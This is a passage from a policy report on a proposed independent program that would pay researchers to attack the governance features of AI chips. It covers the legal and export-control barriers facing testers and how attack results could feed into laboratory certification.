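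Testers could do much of the software work remotely on a few shared servers, leaving most of the chips for physical attacks. They could also practice on a cheaper product that contains the same security block, much as Roche did before attacking the YubiKey. The final demonstration should still use the AI chip, because a faster, more complicated chip may respond quite differently to a glitch or laser pulse.

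### Researchers shut out by law

US export controls would make it difficult to send advanced AI chips to researchers in China. Sharing confidential design documents may be a problem even inside the United States, where giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen can legally count as an export. The operator could reduce these problems by using public documents where possible and placing test laboratories in several allied countries.

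China's 2021 rules, which stop researchers there from giving undisclosed flaws to Pwn2Own, would also stop them from submitting attacks to an independent operator. They might be able to report directly to the maker, but the operator would then depend on the maker to pass the report along, and no one independent would judge the attack.

The same rules require covered companies to report a flaw in their products to China's industry ministry within two days of learning about it. If a participating maker is covered, the Chinese government could learn of a flaw in a governance feature long before the regulator responds. It isn't clear how the duty applies to a foreign company that receives a report outside China. The operator would need an answer before sharing any attack method with such a maker, and might at first have to share only the attack's cost.

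These barriers would exclude many researchers with relevant skills. Paid teams from Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea and Europe could replace some of the expertise, but not the knowledge of attacks already circulating among smugglers in China. The report should state which countries' researchers couldn't take part, so that a regulator doesn't mistake the program for a worldwide test.

### Legal risk to testers

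Breaking a chip's restrictions can expose researchers to legal claims even if they own the chip. US copyright law generally forbids bypassing digital locks. An exemption for good-faith security research, which the Library of Congress renewed in 2024, covers breaking a lock but not distributing tools to do it. That could be a problem for a program whose winners must hand over working attacks. Every participating chipmaker should therefore promise in writing not to sue testers who follow the rules, and the operator should receive the tools under the same agreement.

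Under the Chip Security Act, a laboratory in Europe that tampers with test chips could generate a stream of reports about suspected smuggling. The March version that Rehman quotes would have required companies to report evidence of tampering with exported chips, including attempts. The June text that Huizenga offered lets Commerce include this duty in its final rule but doesn't require it. That text excludes chips inside the United States from its requirements, but test chips abroad would need an exemption. The program's operator could register their serial numbers with Commerce before testing begins.

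### Using the results in laboratory certificates

Certificates and attack programs could support each other. The three goals could become threats in a protection profile for AI chip governance features. A maker that claimed to meet the profile couldn't then get a certificate that covered the block storing the chip's identity key but not the firmware enforcing the license. In the EU, the new profile could build on the existing profile for secure subsystems.

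Laboratories would still test the chips that attract no outside interest. Evaluators could add the winning attacks to the catalog they must consider for other products, and replace some of their estimates with the measured hours and costs. A successful attack on a certified chip could trigger a reassessment under the EU's 2025 rules.

The program would also test the laboratories' ratings. Suppose a laboratory gives a license check 31 points, enough for the highest band, and a team with ordinary equipment defeats it in 300 hours. The certification body could compare the laboratory's evaluation with the team's attack to find out whether the evaluators missed the attack or overestimated its difficulty. After several rounds, a regulator could see which laboratories' scores tend to match the effort attackers actually need, and give more weight to their certificates.
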